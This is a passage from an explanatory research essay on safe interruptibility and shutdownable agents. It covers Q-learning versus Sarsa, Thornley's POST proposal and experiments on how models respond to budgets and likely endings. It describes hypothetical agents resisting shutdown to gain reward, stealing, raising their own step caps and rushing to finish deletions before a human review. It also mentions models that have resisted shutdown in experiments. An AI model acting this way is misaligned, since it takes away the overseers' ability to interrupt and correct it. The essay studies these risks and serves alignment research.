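Safe interruptibility is the stronger requirement that interruptions make no lasting difference to what the agent learns. The agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, for any interruption rule I and any interruption policy π_INT, there must be some way of raising θ, which scales the probability of interruption, to 1 such that the agent's policy π eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The two policies are compared in the situations the agent reaches while people keep interrupting it.

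θ has to start below 1, because an agent that always stops in some situation never learns what would have followed. Early in training, the agent therefore ignores some interruptions. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets θ to 1 − c/√n after n visits to a situation. With c = 1, the agent ignores one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is already safely interruptible under certain conditions. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from action a in situation s. After each step, it moves this estimate toward

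y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the new situation. The target assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption then forces it to do something else. Researchers call such an algorithm off-policy, because it learns the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

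Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives the trip a target of 0.9 whether or not a person stops the robot. Sarsa gives it a target of 0.9 if nobody stops the robot and 0 if somebody does, which averages 0.45 if the robot is stopped half the time. If sorting boxes inside is worth 0.6, a robot trained with Q-learning goes outside and one trained with Sarsa stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by calculating its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

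This is close to the rule for time limits that exist only in training, where the agent also estimates value as if the run had continued past the time-out. Ignoring a training-only limit does no harm because the limit is gone by the time people use the agent. But people go on interrupting the robot, and because it ignores the interruptions when it estimates value, it will keep going out even though it loses half its trips to the rain.

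The result may not carry over to language models. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations that the agent keeps revisiting, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. GRPO, which many of the training studies used, is a policy-search method. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried something similar by leaving truncated rollouts out of the update, and it did little to undo the harm of the cap.

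An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to save its work. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. They want the agent to accept the stop and limit the damage to its current tasks, and they think this may require a completely different solution. A token limit with a countdown is a scheduled interruption, so their method doesn't cover the case where budget awareness is most useful.

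### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a solution that allows more preparation. The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent trained this way can prefer one ten-step run to another because the work is better, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run. For Thornley, this means that it chooses between them at random.

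In practice, most actions leave several lengths possible and change only how likely each is. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality, meaning the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of a second step, in which it makes two more. If it resists shutdown, it makes no paperclips in the first step, but its chance of a second step rises to 90%.

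| | Total if it stops after one step | Total if it stops after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length, and allowing it yields one more paperclip in both cases.

The same indifference can make an agent reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes it very likely that someone will shut the agent down before it can earn another $100. A neutral agent that cares only about the user's bank balance steals, because stealing earns more whether the agent is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or not ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can at least shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid theft.

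Preparing for a stop is compatible with the proposal. In the full version of the proposal, the agent adds up an action's value over all possible run lengths, using weights fixed in training, and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an early stop and a late stop have equal weight. Before starting a check that would raise a draft's value from 0.70 to 0.95, the agent can save the draft, which lowers its final score by 0.10. If it saves, it scores 0.60 after an early stop and 0.85 after a late one, for a total of 1.45. If it doesn't save, it scores 0 after an early stop and 0.95 after a late one, for a total of 0.95. The agent should therefore save the draft.

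Reacting to a countdown is harder to reconcile with the rule. Suppose the agent can't save its draft and must either submit it now or check it first. If training gave early stops a weight of 0.1 and late stops 0.9, checking gets a weighted score of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and submitting gets 0.70, so the agent checks. It makes the same choice when a countdown shows that an early stop is almost certain, because the rule ignores that probability. An agent that followed the rule strictly could prepare for stops in general but wouldn't hurry as one approached.

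A developer can avoid this problem with Thornley's definition of shutdown, under which an agent is shut down only when it receives a particular signal. A collision with a car then doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot can wait for a gap in the traffic. If the developer also excludes token limits, the agent can respond to a countdown in the usual way, but Neutrality no longer prevents it from giving something up to postpone the limit, for instance by raising its own cap. The developer has to choose, for each kind of stop, whether the agent should plan around it or be indifferent to its timing.

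Tests of the proposal on language models are at an early stage. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward that shrinks the more often an agent has already chosen the same run length. A follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, used it to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Qwen's probability of choosing the long runs fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards. On new questions that offered a better chance of a long run in return for a lower score at every length, the average probability of accepting fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

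The trained models scored almost perfectly on usefulness, but the study measures usefulness relative to the length that the model chose. A model can therefore end half its runs early and still get a perfect score, although a user would probably call that premature wrap-up. Thornley expects agents to stop choosing run lengths at random in deployment, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible and so never faces a pure choice between a short run and a long one. Thorstad (2026) is more skeptical, arguing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the problem greatly reduce performance.

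### Competence or warning sign

Budget awareness is arguably ordinary competence. People plan around deadlines, and agents that know about a firm limit can do much better work, as the budget tracker's effect on coding tasks suggests. Budget awareness also helps anyone who needs to stop an agent. An operator who gives an agent ten minutes' notice during a database migration wants a consistent database and a note on what remains to be done, and an agent that doesn't plan for the stop may provide neither.

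The reported failures are also evidence against resistance to being stopped. An agent that rushes gives up budget it could have used, and one that offers a handoff is proposing that a fresh session replace it. An agent that wanted to stay in operation would probably use its full budget and avoid handoffs.

The more worrying interpretation is that training can teach a model to act in advance on a cue that a stop is coming. Small models trained with capped rollouts kept stopping early after the cap was lifted, and those trained with stated budgets learned to adjust their behavior to a number in the prompt. The cue doesn't have to be a token count. If people often interrupt an agent at recognizable moments, such as just before it changes a live system, further training could teach it to anticipate those interruptions too.

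This could weaken human control even if the agent never resists shutdown. Like the warehouse robot, it might avoid work that people tend to interrupt, even when they want that work done. It might also rush to finish before anyone can interrupt. If an agent expects a reviewer at 5 p.m. and hurries to finish deleting old records by 4:55, the review comes too late to prevent the deletion.

In theory, little has to change for an agent that anticipates a stop to start resisting it. The standard calculation for a limited budget assumes that the time of the stop is fixed. If the agent can postpone the stop, then by the same calculation it should do so whenever the extra reward outweighs what it gives up, as it does for the paperclip agent.

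Thorstad identifies a gap in arguments of this kind. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying in operation can help with one goal without helping with all of them together. An agent can work faster to meet a deadline and still leave the deadline alone because it lacks permission to move it.

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but this doesn't establish a link between resistance and budget awareness, because a model may resist only to finish its task, whether or not it reacts to countdowns. To look for a link, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a countdown to the end of each attempt and one without. They could then give both copies a way to raise their own step limit but forbid them to use it. If the copy trained with a countdown broke the rule more often, that would be evidence that budget awareness can lead to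 resistance.

### A game with a known chance of ending

Experiments with repeated games can test one part of the worrying interpretation, that models act on a predicted end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and told them the game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

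Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player first betrays it, then always betrays, and let d be the chance of another round. Always cooperating earns 3 / (1 − d) points on average, while always betraying earns 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more, so against this opponent a player should cooperate when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25% and betray when it is 75%.

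| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the side of the threshold where theory predicts it would. GPT-4o mini had the same information but cooperated more than before, and as a result it lost so many points relative to its rivals that it was eliminated from the tournament.

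The models also explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a sample of the explanations. In the game with a 75% chance of ending, 146 of the 148 Gemini explanations on which the two labels agreed mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. In the game with a 25% chance, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the moves where its explanation mentioned the game's length and in 82% of the others. This is consistent with Gemini basing its moves on when the game was likely to end, although models' explanations don't always reliably reflect why they made a move.

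A general-purpose model can change its behavior drastically when a stop becomes likely, but another model of the same generation may not. The experiment ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old. It also provides no evidence about resistance to being stopped, because no move affects when the game ends.

The collapse of Gemini's cooperation does suggest another way an expected stop could matter. In this game, the threat of later retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile, and a likely end weakens that threat. An agent that followed rules only because people could correct it later would likewise have less reason to follow them near the end of its run. The game doesn't show whether any agent's good behavior depends on the prospect of correction, since the prompt told the models to maximize their own scores.

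### Hiding a limit or misstating it

Developers have to decide what to tell an agent about its limits while these questions are still unsettled. Hiding the budget count, as Anthropic recommends for Fable 5 where possible, removes one trigger for rushing but leaves the agent unprepared for a hard limit. The harness can make up for this by saving the work automatically, or by giving one warning while there is still enough budget to save it. The timing matters because a model such as Opus 5.5 may respond to the warning by ending the task.

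How much notice a person should give before stopping an agent depends on the reason for the stop. Before routine maintenance, an operator can announce the time and ask for a handoff. An operator who has seen the agent doing damage should stop it without warning, since notice would give it time to finish.

Misstating a limit is riskier than hiding it. Cognition's trick with the larger window misstated the limit, and a standard promise of ample room can do the same. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a much more extensive deception. When a person interrupts a learning agent, the system would make the agent believe it is still acting on the world and earning reward, so that it doesn't learn that interruptions reduce its reward.

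Thornley objects to the related idea of making an agent falsely believe that shutdown is impossible. The belief may be hard to instill, the agent may discover that it is false, and if it doesn't, the belief may distort its others. An agent may more easily discover that a statement about its token limit is false, because a visible countdown can contradict it.

If such messages are often false, an agent may do better to ignore them. In the earlier example, an agent with an unsaved draft should start a check only if the chance of a cut-off is below about 26%. Suppose the limit cuts off the check whenever the promise of ample room is false. If the promise is false more than about 26% of the time, the agent should submit the draft at once, even when there is room. A model could learn to ignore such messages in training, or after a few false ones in the same session, although the experiments on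 budgets haven't measured either effect. The loss of trust could also affect human interruptions, because an operator who truthfully tells an agent that its work is saved and it can stop needs the agent to believe the message.
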